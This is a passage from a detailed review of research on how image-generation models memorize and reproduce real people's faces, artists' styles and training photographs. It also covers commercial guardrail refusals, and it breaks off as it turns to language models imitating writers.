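Verma and colleagues estimated the imitation threshold, the number of training images above which a model starts to reproduce a person's face or an artist's style from the name. They used finished image models and counted the training images of hundreds of people and artists. Unlike researchers who invent biographies, they could not decide how often each person appeared in the training data, because the people were real and their images came from the web.

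The ideal experiment would train many models to find the smallest number of photographs a model needs to reproduce one person's face. Researchers might first train a model on a dataset that contains 50,000 photographs of the person. If it can draw the face, they train another with 25,000, and if it can't, with 75,000. They keep halving the range until they find the smallest number that works. Searching a range of 100,000 takes about 17 models. Verma and colleagues put the cost at about $10 million, which fits a reported price of $600,000 for training Stable Diffusion once. The result would apply only to that person.

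They instead compared different people within the same model. If a model can't draw someone who appears in 100 training images but can draw someone who appears in 1,000, the first person might also have become recognisable with 1,000. This reasoning works only if the two people are alike in everything else that affects learning.

### How the researchers counted images

The study used four sets of 400 names: celebrities, politicians, classical artists and modern artists. Some names had no training images, while Donald Trump had about 362,000. The researchers searched the captions of the LAION datasets for each name and downloaded up to 100,000 of the matching images. On average, only 60% of these showed the person named. For example, some pictures whose captions mention Mary Lee Pfeiffer, Tom Cruise's mother, don't show her.

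To remove the other 40%, the researchers compared each face with up to ten reference photographs from a Google image search. A program picked out a group of similar faces from the first hundred results, and the researchers checked them by hand because the most common face is sometimes a more famous relative's. For Miguel Bezos, the program had chosen pictures of Jeff Bezos. The researchers counted a training image if it contained a face whose cosine similarity to a reference photograph was above 0.46. This cut-off perfectly separated reference photographs of the same person from those of different people, since the average similarity was at least 0.56 for the same person and at most 0.36 for different people.

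The method misses pictures whose captions do not name the person. To estimate how many, Verma and colleagues searched 100,000 random LAION images for the faces of ten very famous people. They found Abraham Lincoln in 52, only one of which had a caption that named him. The other 51 are 98% of the Lincoln pictures found, though the researchers considered the loss small because they are only 0.051% of the 100,000 images. For all ten people, the search found 120 faces, only six of them in pictures whose captions named the person. Some of these matches may be errors, and some captions may have used another form of the name, such as a title or surname. Unless most of the matches were errors, the study counts only pictures that appear with a particular name, which may be a small part of all the pictures of a person. That count is probably still better for predicting what the name will produce, because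 a picture without the name does little to connect the name with the face.

About 26% of the image links no longer worked. The researchers say they scaled up the counts only for names with more than 100,000 matching images, so the counts near the threshold may be too low. If the missing images were typical, a count of 399 would correspond to about 540 images in the original dataset. The method also doesn't remove copies, so 400 copies of one publicity photograph would count the same as 400 different photographs, although a model learns much more about a person's appearance from different ones.

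### How they located the threshold

Each model generated 1,000 images per name, 200 for each of five prompts. The prompts for people asked for close-up portraits and differed from the training captions, to make copies of training images less likely. The imitation score is the average cosine similarity between the generated images and the ten training images most like them. Comparing them with all the training images would have penalized a model for learning only one of a person's looks. For example, the training photographs of Samuel L. Jackson show him at different ages, with and without hair and a beard, but the model always drew him middle-aged and bald.

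The choice of recognition network also mattered. The researchers first tried a network called Facenet, but its scores differed drastically between demographic groups. In a comparison of several networks, Facenet wrongly matched different people in 14% of cases for White men and 36% for Black women. The rates for the network the researchers chose were 3% and 8%.

They then sorted the names by number of images and used an algorithm called PELT to find where the average score changed. In its simplest form, such an algorithm tries every position t in the sorted list and calculates how far the scores s on each side lie from their own average:

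cost(t) = Σ (sᵢ − m₁)² for i ≤ t, plus Σ (sᵢ − m₂)² for i > t

Here m₁ is the average score up to position t and m₂ the average after it. Suppose six people, ordered by number of images, score 0.02, 0.04, 0.03, 0.25, 0.28 and 0.26. Without a split, the squared differences from the average add up to 0.08. Splitting after the second person reduces this total to 0.04, and splitting after the third reduces it to less than 0.001, so the algorithm places the change there. It adds a penalty for each split to avoid reacting to every small variation, but it can still find several changes. The researchers used the earliest one as the threshold.

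An algorithm of this kind can also find a change point in scores that rise gradually, because two averages fit a slope better than one. A change point therefore does not prove that models suddenly become able to reproduce people at that number of images.

### Thresholds for four models

Verma and colleagues tested an early latent diffusion model and three versions of Stable Diffusion. Their final estimates, published in December 2025, are in numbers of images:

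| Model | Image–caption pairs in training data | Celebrities | Politicians | Classical artists | Modern artists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent diffusion model | 400 million | 626 | 449 | 416 | 412 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 | 2.3 billion | 399 | 284 | 304 | 208 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2.3 billion | 371 | 302 | 302 | 212 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 5.85 billion | 617 | 385 | 330 | 292 |

The thresholds do not fall steadily as the dataset grows. The researchers suspect that version 2.1 has higher thresholds than 1.1 and 1.5 because it uses a different text encoder, the part of the model that turns a prompt into numbers. The five versions from 1.1 to 1.5 share an encoder and gave similar results for politicians, which fits this explanation. However, version 2.1 also had different training data, so the comparison cannot isolate the encoder's effect.

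The celebrity threshold for Stable Diffusion 1.1 appears in the study both as 399 ± 3 and as 399 ± 85. The researchers estimated each threshold 1,000 times, using a different random sample of the names each time, and averaged the results. The two figures fit together if 85 is the standard deviation of the 1,000 estimates, which measures how widely they spread, and 3 is the standard error of their average:

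85 / √1,000 ≈ 2.7

For the other three sets, the same calculation converts 87, 56 and 26 into the study's figures of 3, 2 and 1.

The standard error measures only how precisely the repetitions determine the average. Running 100,000 repetitions would reduce it to about 0.3 without adding any celebrities to the study. The ±85, which gives a range of roughly 310 to 480 images, is more useful because it measures how much the estimate depends on which celebrities are in the sample. By the same reasoning, the standard error of 5 for celebrities in version 2.1 implies a spread of about 160. Neither the ±85 nor the 160 measures how much the threshold varies from one person to another.

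With spreads this wide, the difference between 399 for celebrities and 284 for politicians could be due to the choice of names. Celebrities had the higher threshold in all four models, but the models were tested on the same people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers suggest that politicians are easier to learn because more of their pictures show them alone. Among people with fewer than 1,000 images, politicians had about twice as many such pictures as celebrities.

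The estimates also depend on how they are calculated. *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* (Verma, Rassin and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, calculated the threshold once for each set, without resampling. Its thresholds for Stable Diffusion 1.1 were 364 for celebrities, 234 for politicians, 112 for classical artists and 198 for modern artists. In the final version, the threshold for classical artists is almost three times as high, and every other estimate for the three versions of Stable Diffusion is also higher. One possible reason is that a smaller sample gives the algorithm less evidence of a slight early rise in the scores, so it places the first change later.

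### Checks with human raters and further training

Fifteen people rated 100 generated images of 40 celebrities from 1 to 5 for similarity to real photographs. Half of the celebrities had more training images than the threshold and half had fewer. The ratings had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the imitation score. With ratings of 3 or more counted as successful imitation, the threshold matched the raters' judgement for 33 of the 40 celebrities. For art, one expert rated five images in each of 20 styles. The correlation was 0.91, and the threshold matched the expert's judgement for 19 of the 20 styles.

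These results are good evidence that the score reflects what people see and that models reproduce people with many training images better than people with few. They are weaker evidence that the threshold is exactly 399. Fewer than 30 of the 400 celebrities had counts within 85 of that number, so a random sample of 40 would include only about three of them. A threshold of 300 or 500 might have matched the raters' judgments about as well.

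The researchers also came closer to the ideal experiment by giving Stable Diffusion 1.4 further training on ten politicians who had become well known only after its data was collected. They trained a separate copy for each politician, mixing between 50 and 800 photographs with random LAION images to make a total of 10,000, and used each image once. The average imitation score rose with the number of photographs:

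| Photographs of the politician | Average score | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.07 | – |
| 100 | 0.16 | +0.09 |
| 150 | 0.19 | +0.03 |
| 200 | 0.21 | +0.02 |
| 250 | 0.26 | +0.05 |
| 300 | 0.27 | +0.01 |
| 400 | 0.29 | +0.02 |
| 800 | 0.34 | +0.05 |

Politicians above the threshold in the original model had an average score of 0.26. The new politicians reached this average with 250 photographs, close to the threshold of 234 found for version 1.4, so the researchers concluded that their method is accurate.

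The figure of 234 comes from a single calculation with the full set of politicians, and the final estimates do not include version 1.4. For versions 1.1 and 1.5, which gave the same 234 in single calculations, the resampled estimates are 284 and 302. The figure of 250 is 7% above 234 but 12% to 17% below the resampled estimates. This is still fairly close, but the agreement is hard to interpret because of the criterion. The new politicians needed 250 photographs to match an average score of 0.26, which includes politicians with many thousands of images, such as Barack Obama, who had about 261,000. A politician who has just crossed the threshold would probably score lower.

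Further training also gives each photograph much more weight. The photographs of a politician with 250 made up one in 40 of the images, compared with about one in 8 million for someone at the threshold in the original data. In the experiments with invented biographies, both this share and the number of exposures affected learning. The scores rose most between 50 and 100 photographs and then mostly in small steps, with no jump at 250. The experiment is strong evidence that additional photographs cause a better likeness, but it gives little reason to think there is a sharp threshold.

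### Names with two spellings and photographs of groups

Some people did not fit the pattern. The actress Thandiwe Newton had only 172 images but an imitation score of 0.26, while celebrities with similar counts scored 0.01 and 0.04. For most of her career, captions had spelled her name "Thandie". A search for that spelling found another 12,177 images, which put her far above the threshold. The text encoder gives the two spellings almost the same representation, with a cosine similarity of 0.96, so the model can apply what it learned from one to the other. Similar spelling does not guarantee this, since "Jolie Fuster" produces a stranger instead of Jodie Foster.

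Other names on the celebrity list probably lead to undercounting. The list gives 980 images for the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo under the misspelling "Christiano", and 508 for the basketball player Kareem Abdul-Jabbar under his former name, "Lew Alcindor". Among artists, Gustav Adolf Mossa has 19 images under his full name, but a search for "Mossa" finds 15,850. Verma and colleagues also attributed the high score of Wilhelm von Kaulbach, who has 81 images, to the 978 under "Von Kaulbach". That explanation is less certain because other painters in his family shared his surname.

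Verma and colleagues conclude that they missed many images of every person with a low count and a high score, mostly because of aliases. The explanation is convincing for Newton. However, checking only the people the model reproduces well cannot show how many others also have uncounted images but are not reproduced. A fairer test would search for the aliases of all 400 celebrities and then re-estimate the threshold.

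Other people had many images but low scores. Cacee Cobb had 706, well above the threshold, but she was alone in only six of them. Sofia Hellqvist was alone in 67 of 1,296, and Charli D'Amelio in 82 of 472. Group photographs could explain about 20% of such exceptions, and the researchers found no common cause for the rest.

A group photograph makes it harder for a model to learn which face a name belongs to. If a woman appears with different people in each picture, a model could in principle learn which face is hers, because it is the only one that always occurs with her name. This is harder if she usually appears with the same friend, whose face then occurs with her name about as often as her own. A picture of her alone avoids the problem. If only solo pictures counted, Cobb would have six images and would no longer be an exception.

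Both kinds of exception suggest that the number of clear pairings between a face and a name, or a close variant of it, predicts a likeness better than the number of captioned pictures. The researchers did not estimate a threshold for the number of clear pairings.

### Whether people and photographs are interchangeable

Comparing different people requires three assumptions, which Verma and colleagues tested and considered valid. One is that people with the same number of images would have about the same score. They found an average score difference of 0.0007 for celebrities and 0.0023 for politicians across all pairs of people whose image counts differed by less than 10. But positive and negative differences cancel out in this average, so two pairs with differences of +0.25 and −0.25 would average 0. Newton's score differs from those of her neighbours in the list by more than 0.2.

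The pairs also come disproportionately from people the models could not draw. About 50 of the celebrities had fewer than 10 images each, and they alone form more than 1,200 pairs, nearly all of which should have scores close to zero. A better test would compare the absolute differences among people with a few hundred images, where a threshold would matter.

Another assumption is that nothing else affects both the number of images and the score. In the further training, the researchers chose the number of photographs themselves, which removes such influences from that experiment, but they may still be present in the LAION data from which the threshold comes. The new politicians' photographs also came from Google Images, where a search for a name may return clearer pictures than LAION contains.

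The researchers also assumed that every image of a person contributes equally. For each of five people, they trained the model on 400 photographs drawn at random from a larger collection, and repeated this 20 times. Each person's scores had a standard deviation of only 0.02 or 0.03, which shows that one random selection works about as well as another. But the scores would also be similar if half of the photographs were useless, since nearly every selection would then contain about 200 useful ones. The evidence on group photographs counts against the assumption, and Verma and colleagues had acknowledged in the earlier version that "not all images are created equal".

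### Why a group threshold does not protect an individual

Verma and colleagues suggest that developers could use the threshold as a guide to protecting privacy, and that a model cannot reproduce someone who appears in fewer training images than that. They also state that the threshold applies to a group, such as celebrities, and not to any particular member. It is therefore a poor guarantee for an individual. The algorithm finds where the group's average score rises, but a safe limit would have to be lower than the threshold of the person who is easiest to learn.

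After further training on 400 photographs of each person, the average score was 0.30 for Akshata Murty and 0.38 for Hashim Safi al-Din. This 0.08 difference is as large as the average gain from going from 250 to 800 photographs. Distinctive features might explain it, but so might better photographs or a recognition network that gives some faces higher scores. The study did not measure distinctiveness, so it cannot separate these explanations.

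Fame could also affect the estimate through the quality of the training data. Famous people probably have sharper and more varied photographs, more accurate captions and more solo portraits. The researchers say they didn't account for image resolution, variety or how well captions match images. If these improve with fame, better data explains some of the rise in scores that the method attributes to frequency. The further training is good evidence that frequency matters even without these differences, because each politician's photographs came from the same source however many the researchers used. But it can't show how much of the difference between celebrities in LAION is due to frequency.

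A developer who relied on the threshold would also need to count correctly. One who searched only for "Thandiwe Newton" would find 172 pictures and conclude that she was below the threshold, although the training data contained another 12,177 under "Thandie". A model may also memorize a single photograph exactly after far fewer than 200 copies, and the result would still be a likeness. Verma and colleagues noted that underestimating the threshold is safer than overestimating it, but the data do not show how low a safe limit would have to be.

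### How often models reproduce an artist's style

Art styles are harder to count and score than faces. The researchers' face classifier made no errors on the reference photographs, but their art style classifier was about 95% accurate and could not distinguish Kitagawa Utamaro's prints from Tsukioka Yoshitoshi's. Paintings by different artists also often have a lot in common, so artists who hardly appear in the training data still have an imitation score of about 0.2, compared with about 0 for people who hardly appear in it. A high score may therefore mean that the model has learned a movement such as Impressionism rather than one Impressionist's style.

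Moayeri, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Artistic Copyright Infringements in the Era of Text-to-Image Generative Models*, used a stricter test. They collected about 91,000 works by 372 artists with at least 100 works each on the website WikiArt, and trained a classifier called DeepMatch to identify the artist. DeepMatch matches a set of pictures to an artist only if it attributes at least half of them to that artist. On works held out from training, it identified the artist of 72.8% of individual pictures and matched 89.3% of the artists. Most of the artists it failed to match had styles close to another artist's. For example, it could not distinguish the painter Jamie Wyeth from his father Andrew.

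The team then prompted three image models with the artists' names and the titles of their works, and ran DeepMatch on the results. On average, it matched only 20.2% of the artists. About a quarter had fewer than 5% of their generated pictures assigned to them, while 16, including Van Gogh, Monet and Renoir, had more than 75%. When the researchers asked Stable Diffusion 2 for 1,500 specific works by Van Gogh, the pictures usually had his style but were rarely close to the original, so the matches do not simply reflect copies of famous paintings.

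The match rate depends on the request and the classifier. When the prompts named an everyday object and a place instead of the title of a work, the match rate fell to 8%. Classifiers with more layers recognised real works about as well as simpler classifiers did but recognised fewer generated works, possibly because they had adapted too closely to real paintings. A person might therefore have recognised some of the artists that DeepMatch missed. DeepMatch may also produce false matches, because if only one of the 372 artists works in a tradition, it may assign any picture in that tradition to that artist. The ranking of artists was more stable than the percentages, as different classifiers largely agreed on which styles the models reproduced best.

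Many artists with 100 works on WikiArt probably have several hundred images in LAION, so a match rate of 20% seems low beside a threshold of 200 to 400 images. But the two studies used different criteria. Verma and colleagues looked for a rise in similarity to the artist's own work, while Moayeri and colleagues required the pictures to resemble that artist more than any of 371 others. In a small evaluation with human raters, some generated pictures failed because they did not match the artist's style, and others because they resembled a similar artist just as closely. A model probably needs more images, or an artist with a more distinctive style, to pass the stricter test.

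Moayeri and colleagues point out that the 16 artists whom the models reproduced best include some who are less well known and still alive, such as the Polish surrealist Jacek Yerka. Verma and colleagues found about 2,160 images of his work in the training data, compared with about 172,000 for Van Gogh. Yerka's count is still several times the highest threshold for modern artists, which helps to explain why the models reproduce his work well. His unusual style may also help, but neither study compared artists with the same number of images whose work differed in distinctiveness.

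## Testing finished image models with people's names

Researchers can count a person's training images only if they have access to the training data, which many companies do not publish. Alper and colleagues instead looked for signs of identity memorization in a model's output. They asked four image models for pictures of 1,269 real people and the same number of invented people, and used Wikipedia page views as a rough measure of fame.

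### How the researchers chose the names

About 190,000 biographical articles in the English Wikipedia had at least ten views on 1 January 2026. Most had few views, so a random sample would have contained hardly any celebrities. Alper and colleagues sorted the people into bands by the logarithm of their views, drew evenly from the bands, and kept those with a freely licensed photograph in which software could detect a face. The final list runs from the singer Shakira, with about 99,000 views that day, to the businessman Remo Ruffini, with about ten.

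A program then altered each name by replacing every part with the most similarly spelled name that began with the same letter. "Katie Holmes" became "Kathie Holes", and "Diana Ross" became "Dyana Rossi". None of the altered names matched anyone among the 190,000. An altered name usually keeps the original's hints about gender and origin, so if the two names produce clearly different kinds of output, the model has probably learned something about the real person.

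The control is imperfect because some altered names look odd, such as "Whitley Blaže" for Whitney Blake. The altered names produced slightly more varied faces than 100 other names made by shuffling real first names and surnames, so unusual spelling could explain a little of the difference between real and altered names.

### Two signals that need no photograph

For each name, the researchers generated four images and turned the faces into embeddings of length 1. The first signal, dispersion, measures how much the faces vary:

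δ = (|e₁ − ē|² + |e₂ − ē|² + … + |eₖ − ē|²) / k

Here ē is the average of the embeddings. Because every embedding has length 1, the formula simplifies to δ = 1 − |ē|². δ is 0 for identical faces and 0.75 for four faces whose embeddings are all at right angles to each other. In the earlier worked example with three-number embeddings, model A's images have a dispersion of 0.19 and model B's have 0.56. The calculation does not use the photograph's embedding p. A low value suggests the model has linked the name to one particular face.

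The second signal, centroid similarity, compares the average face for a name with the averages for other names:

s_cen = the largest value of ê · ê′ over all other names

Here ê is ē scaled to length 1, and ê′ is the same for another name. When a model has not memorized a person, the four faces it generates for the name differ in detail but share a general type, such as a young man of Turkish appearance. Averaging removes much of the detail and leaves the type, which other unfamiliar names also produce. A memorized person's average should be unlike that of any other name, so a low value again suggests memorization. This signal requires images for many other names, but using only 250 made little difference.

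Neither signal shows whose face the model has drawn, so the researchers checked whether the signals predict a likeness. They used them to estimate the average similarity between the faces generated for each name and the person's Wikipedia photograph, testing only on names they had not used to fit the estimate. Together, the signals explained 58% of the variation in similarity for SDXL-Base, a version of Stable Diffusion, and between 33% and 44% for the other three models. Dispersion provided most of the predictive power for SDXL-Base but was less useful for models that draw similar faces whatever the name.

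Four images per name is a small sample. With only two, the figure for SDXL-Base fell from 58% to 49%, so using more than four might have raised it above 58%. When the face-finding software failed, it returned a black square, and four black squares would look like perfect memorization. The researchers therefore excluded names with any such failure, which removed about a fifth of the pairs when they compared real and altered names for SDXL-Base.

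### How well fame predicts a likeness

All four models produced better likenesses of more famous people. The correlation between the logarithm of page views and similarity to the photograph ranged from 0.36 to 0.53, so fame accounted for 13% to 28% of the variation in similarity.

Training frequency may predict likeness better than this result suggests, because one day's page views are a poor substitute for it. The views are from New Year's Day 2026, but the models came out no later than 2024. Someone who became famous in 2025 could have many views but few training images, and a 1990s film star could have thousands of training images but few views that day. Random errors like these weaken a correlation. Page views on English Wikipedia may also understate the fame of people known mainly in other languages.

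Alper and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to tell real names from altered ones using the two signals. They report its performance as an AUC, the probability that it ranks a random real name above a random altered one, which would be 0.5 for guessing.

| Model | All names | More famous half | Less famous half |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL-Base | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| SDXL-Turbo | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
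| Flux1-Dev | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Flux1-Schnell | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.68 |

For the least famous tenth, the AUC was between 0.41 and 0.56, close to guessing. This suggests that the classifier was not detecting altered names by their odd spelling, since that would have worked for obscure people too. The result is weaker evidence that the models had memorized none of these people. The group contains only about 127 names, so chance could easily shift the AUC by 0.04. If a model had memorized one in ten of them and the classifier ranked all of those correctly, the expected AUC would be only about 0.55.

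The study cannot show whether models memorize some demographic groups more than others. About 74% of the people are White and 60% are men. For Flux1-Dev, the signals explained 44% of the variation in similarity for men and 15% for women, but the signals separated real from altered names equally well for both. The same face-recognition network produces the signals and the similarity scores, and its scores match human judgement less closely for women and for Asian people.

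Another limit is that the results apply best to people whose names mainly refer to them. The researchers left out articles whose titles need a qualifier, such as "John Smith (actor)", which excluded many people who share a name with someone better known.

### Why SDXL and Flux differ

The two SDXL models reproduced people more faithfully than the two Flux models did. For example, both SDXL models drew the actress Casey Wilson recognisably, while both Flux models drew generic faces for her name. Model size does not explain this, because the Flux models are larger, with 12 billion parameters compared with 3.5 billion for the SDXL models.

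Users in online forums have suggested that Flux's developer, Black Forest Labs, deleted personal names from the captions or replaced web captions with machine-written descriptions, which would probably not include names. Alper and colleagues treat these ideas as speculation, and the training data is not public.

The paper's results make complete removal unlikely. If Flux1-Dev had learned nothing about names, it should treat real and altered ones alike, but the AUC for the more famous half was 0.89. Its text encoder might explain part of this, because an encoder trained on other data could associate a celebrity's name with an age or a profession. Partial removal would also fit the results.

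Several explanations that have nothing to do with names could also explain the results. Training a model to produce attractive pictures tends to reduce the variety of its output, which might make faces look more alike. The researchers also ran Flux1-Dev at reduced numerical precision and had Flux1-Schnell make each picture in a single step, which may have reduced accuracy. The best test would be to train the same model twice on the same pictures, once with names in the captions and once without.

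Older models can be very good at reproducing people from their names. *ForceForget* (2026), a paper on removing concepts from image models, used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to draw 110 celebrities, and the portraits were highly recognisable to a celebrity-recognition program. However, the names came from earlier research on removing celebrities from models, so the list probably favours people whom such models draw well.

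### Extracting photographs from released models

Low dispersion can also mean that a model has memorized a photograph, because returning the same picture every time gives a dispersion near 0. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) used much the same sign to find copied photographs in Stable Diffusion 1.4.

They began by searching its 160 million training images for near-duplicates, since duplication makes memorization more likely. They took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated images and generated 500 pictures from each, or 175 million in total. If at least ten of the 500 were nearly identical to one another, they flagged the result as a likely copy and compared it with the training images. To measure the difference between two pictures a and b, they used:

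distance = √(((a₁ − b₁)² + … + (a_d − b_d)²) / d)

Here a₁ to a_d are the pixel values of the first picture on a scale from 0 to 1, b₁ to b_d are the pixel values of the second, and d is the number of values. Saving a picture as a lower-quality JPEG changes it by about 0.02. The researchers found 94 copies using a limit of 0.15, and found more by eye, for a total of 109, or about one for every 3,200 captions. A recognisable person was the main subject of 58% of the extracted images.

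When prompted with only the name of the American evangelist Ann Graham Lotz, the model produced a portrait at a distance of just 0.031 from a training image captioned "Living in the light with Ann Graham Lotz". This is evidence of verbatim memorization. A request for a photograph of Barack Obama also produced an unmistakable likeness, but the researchers did not count it as a copy because its distance from every training image was above 0.3. It is evidence of identity memorization instead.

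Most of the extracted images had at least 100 near-copies in the training data, and 100 copies make up less than one in a million training images. The search started from the most duplicated images, so this result does not show that a model needs 100 copies to reproduce an image.

The team repeated the procedure on Imagen, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, and extracted 23 of the 1,000 most duplicated images in its training data. They concluded that Imagen memorized at a much higher rate than Stable Diffusion. The comparison is uneven because Imagen's 1,000 most duplicated images may have far more copies than the typical image among Stable Diffusion's top 350,000.

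A search for outliers gives a fairer comparison. The researchers selected images whose embeddings were far from those of their 1,000 nearest neighbours. They extracted three of 500 such images from Imagen, each of which appeared only once in the training data, and none of 10,000 from Stable Diffusion. Imagen had more parameters, longer training and a smaller dataset, any of which could explain the difference. The three extracted images also fit the finding of López Amado and colleagues that an image far from all others needs fewer copies in the training data to be memorized.

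Extraction probably finds only some of what a model has memorized. Nasr and colleagues trained small models on random halves of CIFAR-10 and extracted 1,280 photographs, about 2.5% of the dataset, from roughly a million generated images. A different method, which tests whether a given photograph was in the training data, identified more than 70% of the training photographs while wrongly flagging 1% of the others.

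### What later research added

Later researchers found a quicker way to detect copied training images. *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that some captions reproduce a training image after a single denoising step. An ordinary caption fits many pictures, so one step should give only a blurred average of them. The paper also reports extracting copies from Midjourney, a commercial system whose training data is secret.

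It also describes duplication as apparently necessary for memorization but not sufficient. The three unique images from Imagen show that duplication is not always necessary. It is also not sufficient, because almost a third of the two billion images used for the first version of Stable Diffusion are near-duplicates and researchers have extracted very few of them. *Responsible Diffusion* (2025), a survey, concludes that extraction succeeds more often when images are duplicated more and that removing duplicates reduces memorization.

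The wording of a caption can also affect which images a model memorizes. The survey describes evidence that the layers connecting a prompt to the picture can overfit to particular words and so memorize the images that go with them. If a rare phrase appears only with copies of one photograph, the model could come to associate the phrase almost exclusively with that photograph.

*Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that earlier extraction methods relied on captions, access to the training data or large-scale filtering. Outsiders usually have neither the captions nor the training data for a commercial model, so their failure to find a particular private photograph is weak evidence that the model has not memorized it.

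### Why a memorized photograph can show an unknown person

A model can memorize a portrait of someone it has not learned to draw, because it learns little from copies of one photograph beyond that photograph. Suppose 300 websites carry the same portrait of a little-known estate agent with the same caption. Given that caption as a prompt, the model may reproduce the portrait, although nothing in the training data shows how her face looks from the side.

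If every copy of an estate agent's portrait in the training data has the caption "Estate agent of the month", that phrase might reproduce the portrait while her name produces a picture of someone else. A test that prompts the model with names, such as NAMESAKES, would then miss the copy.

The opposite mistake is also possible. NAMESAKES uses photographs from Wikipedia as references, and the portrait of Ann Graham Lotz is her Wikipedia profile picture. If a model returned such a picture whenever it received the person's name, both signals and the similarity score could wrongly indicate that it had memorized the person's identity.

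### Refusal and inability in commercial products

Filters in commercial products can hide what a model is able to draw. In *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models*, Hoag, Modas and colleagues at Sony (2026) recorded refusals separately. In March 2026, they tested eleven commercial image models and three open ones on 201 celebrities, fictional characters and company logos. They used three prompts that named each subject and six that only described its appearance. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, then checked the pictures for recognisable subjects.

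Celebrities had the second-lowest refusal rate of the five categories but by far the lowest rate of recognisable pictures. The researchers show the results of 56 requests for each of three subjects, half with the name and half without.

| Subject | Refused | Recognisable | Not recognisable | Recognisable share of returned pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wonder Woman | 15 | 40 | 1 | 98% |
| Apple logo | 4 | 34 | 18 | 65% |
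| Daniel Craig | 7 | 19 | 30 | 39% |

Refusals alone cannot explain the low figure for Craig, but the figure does not prove that the models are unable to reproduce him. One of his descriptions mentions short, dark hair, blue eyes and a strong jawline, which would suit many actors, whereas Wonder Woman's tiara and lasso identify her without her name. Across all the models, only 7% to 8% of the descriptions of celebrities produced a picture that the checker found recognisable. Hoag and colleagues suggest that developers may also have removed celebrities from the training data, made the models unlearn their faces or altered the faces in finished pictures, but the test cannot distinguish these possibilities.

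The three open models never refused, so filters do not explain the differences between them. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium produced recognisable pictures for 6% to 15% of the prompts that described celebrities without naming them, and Flux.1-dev for 1% to 4%, depending on the type of description. This is consistent with Flux's weaker likenesses in NAMESAKES, although these prompts do not test how the models respond to a name.

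Among the commercial models, refusal rates ranged from about 1% for Stability AI's products to about 50% for Amazon's Titan Image G2. Two Amazon models and Runway's Gen-4 Image refused almost every prompt that named a person or character, so their low rates of recognisable pictures are weak evidence of what the underlying models can draw. Calculating the rate from returned pictures only, as in the last column of the table, only partly corrects for refusals, because the refused prompts mostly contained names and so were the most likely to have produced a likeness.

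*IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a test of stereotypes in generated images, had the same problem. Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 44% of prompts about race but only 19% of those about professions, so its average score covered a different mix of prompts than other models' scores did.

Fame also mattered in the Sony test, where the products made recognisable pictures of better-known subjects 1.7 times as often as of less well-known ones, but refused the better-known ones only 1.2 times as often. These ratios include characters and logos, and the checker may simply recognise famous subjects more easily. The checker was right about 68% of the time on a separate set of pictures, where always answering "no" would have been right 54% of the time. It also looked for any known person, character or logo, so a picture of the wrong celebrity could count as recognisable.

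Some products alter what the user requested instead of refusing it. *T2I Content Moderation 2024* found that OpenAI removed the names of elected officials from some prompts before DALL·E 3 received them. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would turn images involving election interference into cartoons, as Pearl (2026) describes in *ChatGPT's Election-Related Anti-Deepfake Measures Are Intriguing, but Incomplete*. A tester who expected a photograph might mistake the cartoon for a poor attempt at one.

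*LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes tests by the Brennan Center, an American policy institute. When asked for an image of someone tampering with mail ballots, Runway drew the scene with ordinary letters instead, a change that can be hard to notice. The fast and slow versions of ChatGPT treated the same request differently, and Meta AI produced a fake document in October that it had refused to make in April. These results may apply only to one version of a product at one time.

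Alper and colleagues' method uses only a system's output, so testers could also apply it to commercial products. If a famous name consistently produced the right face and an altered version of the name did not, the product could reproduce that person from the name. If both names produced strangers, the product might have removed the name from the prompt, or the model might not have learned the face.

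News reports about deepfakes often measure whether a model complies with requests, not how closely its images resemble real people. NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d'images d'OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) reports that OpenAI's new generator produced images spreading false claims about US midterm candidates in 80% of cases, but this figure doesn't measure how closely the images resembled the candidates. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) is evidence of poor moderation, but such images could come from uploaded photographs as well as from names.

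There is less evidence on the newest systems. By October 2026, *False Claims, Credible Images* (2026) had covered newer generators that were not in the Sony test, such as GPT-Image-2 and Grok Imagine 2.0. Hoag and colleagues did not test video models. The Brennan Center did, but it examined whether the products would create deceptive election material, not whether a name alone gives a moving likeness.

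## Tests of whether language models can write like a particular person

Writing like a particular person can involve matching their vocabulary, punctuation, sentence structure, opinions and way of arguing. A model may reproduce some of these and miss others. For example, a generated newspaper column might have the columnist's dry humour and short paragraphs but support a tax the columnist has opposed for years.

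Researchers use software and human readers to judge imitations of a person's writing. Authorship attribution software identifies the most likely author of a text from a list of candidates, while authorship verification software tests whether the same person wrote two texts. Expert readers rely on their knowledge of the writer's work or compare the imitation closely with samples of it. Lay readers usually judge whether the person could plausibly have written the imitation. To test how well a model reproduces someone's opinions, researchers ask the model and the person the same questions and count how often the answers agree.

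A text can easily pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose a blogger's sentences average 12 words, with a standard deviation of 3 between posts, and she uses 2 exclamation marks per 100 words, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A simple style profile measures how far a new post is from these habits:

distance = √(((sentence length − 12) / 3)² + ((exclamation marks − 2) / 0.5)²)

A generated post with 15-word sentences and 2.5 exclamation marks has a distance of 1.4, which is well within her normal range. One with 21-word sentences and no exclamation marks has a distance of 5. The first post matches her profile, but it may contain phrases that the model often uses and she never does. Verification software trained on whole texts could reject it because of those phrases, and so could a friend who knows she hates the restaurant it recommends.

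Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, found this kind of disagreement when three models imitated real bloggers. On a fuller version of such a profile, with many features, the imitations were closer to the right blogger than to other bloggers 83% of the time, about the same as for real posts. But verification software attributed only 19% of the imitations to the blogger, and an AI detector classed only 9% as human writing.

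### Imitating ordinary authors from a few samples

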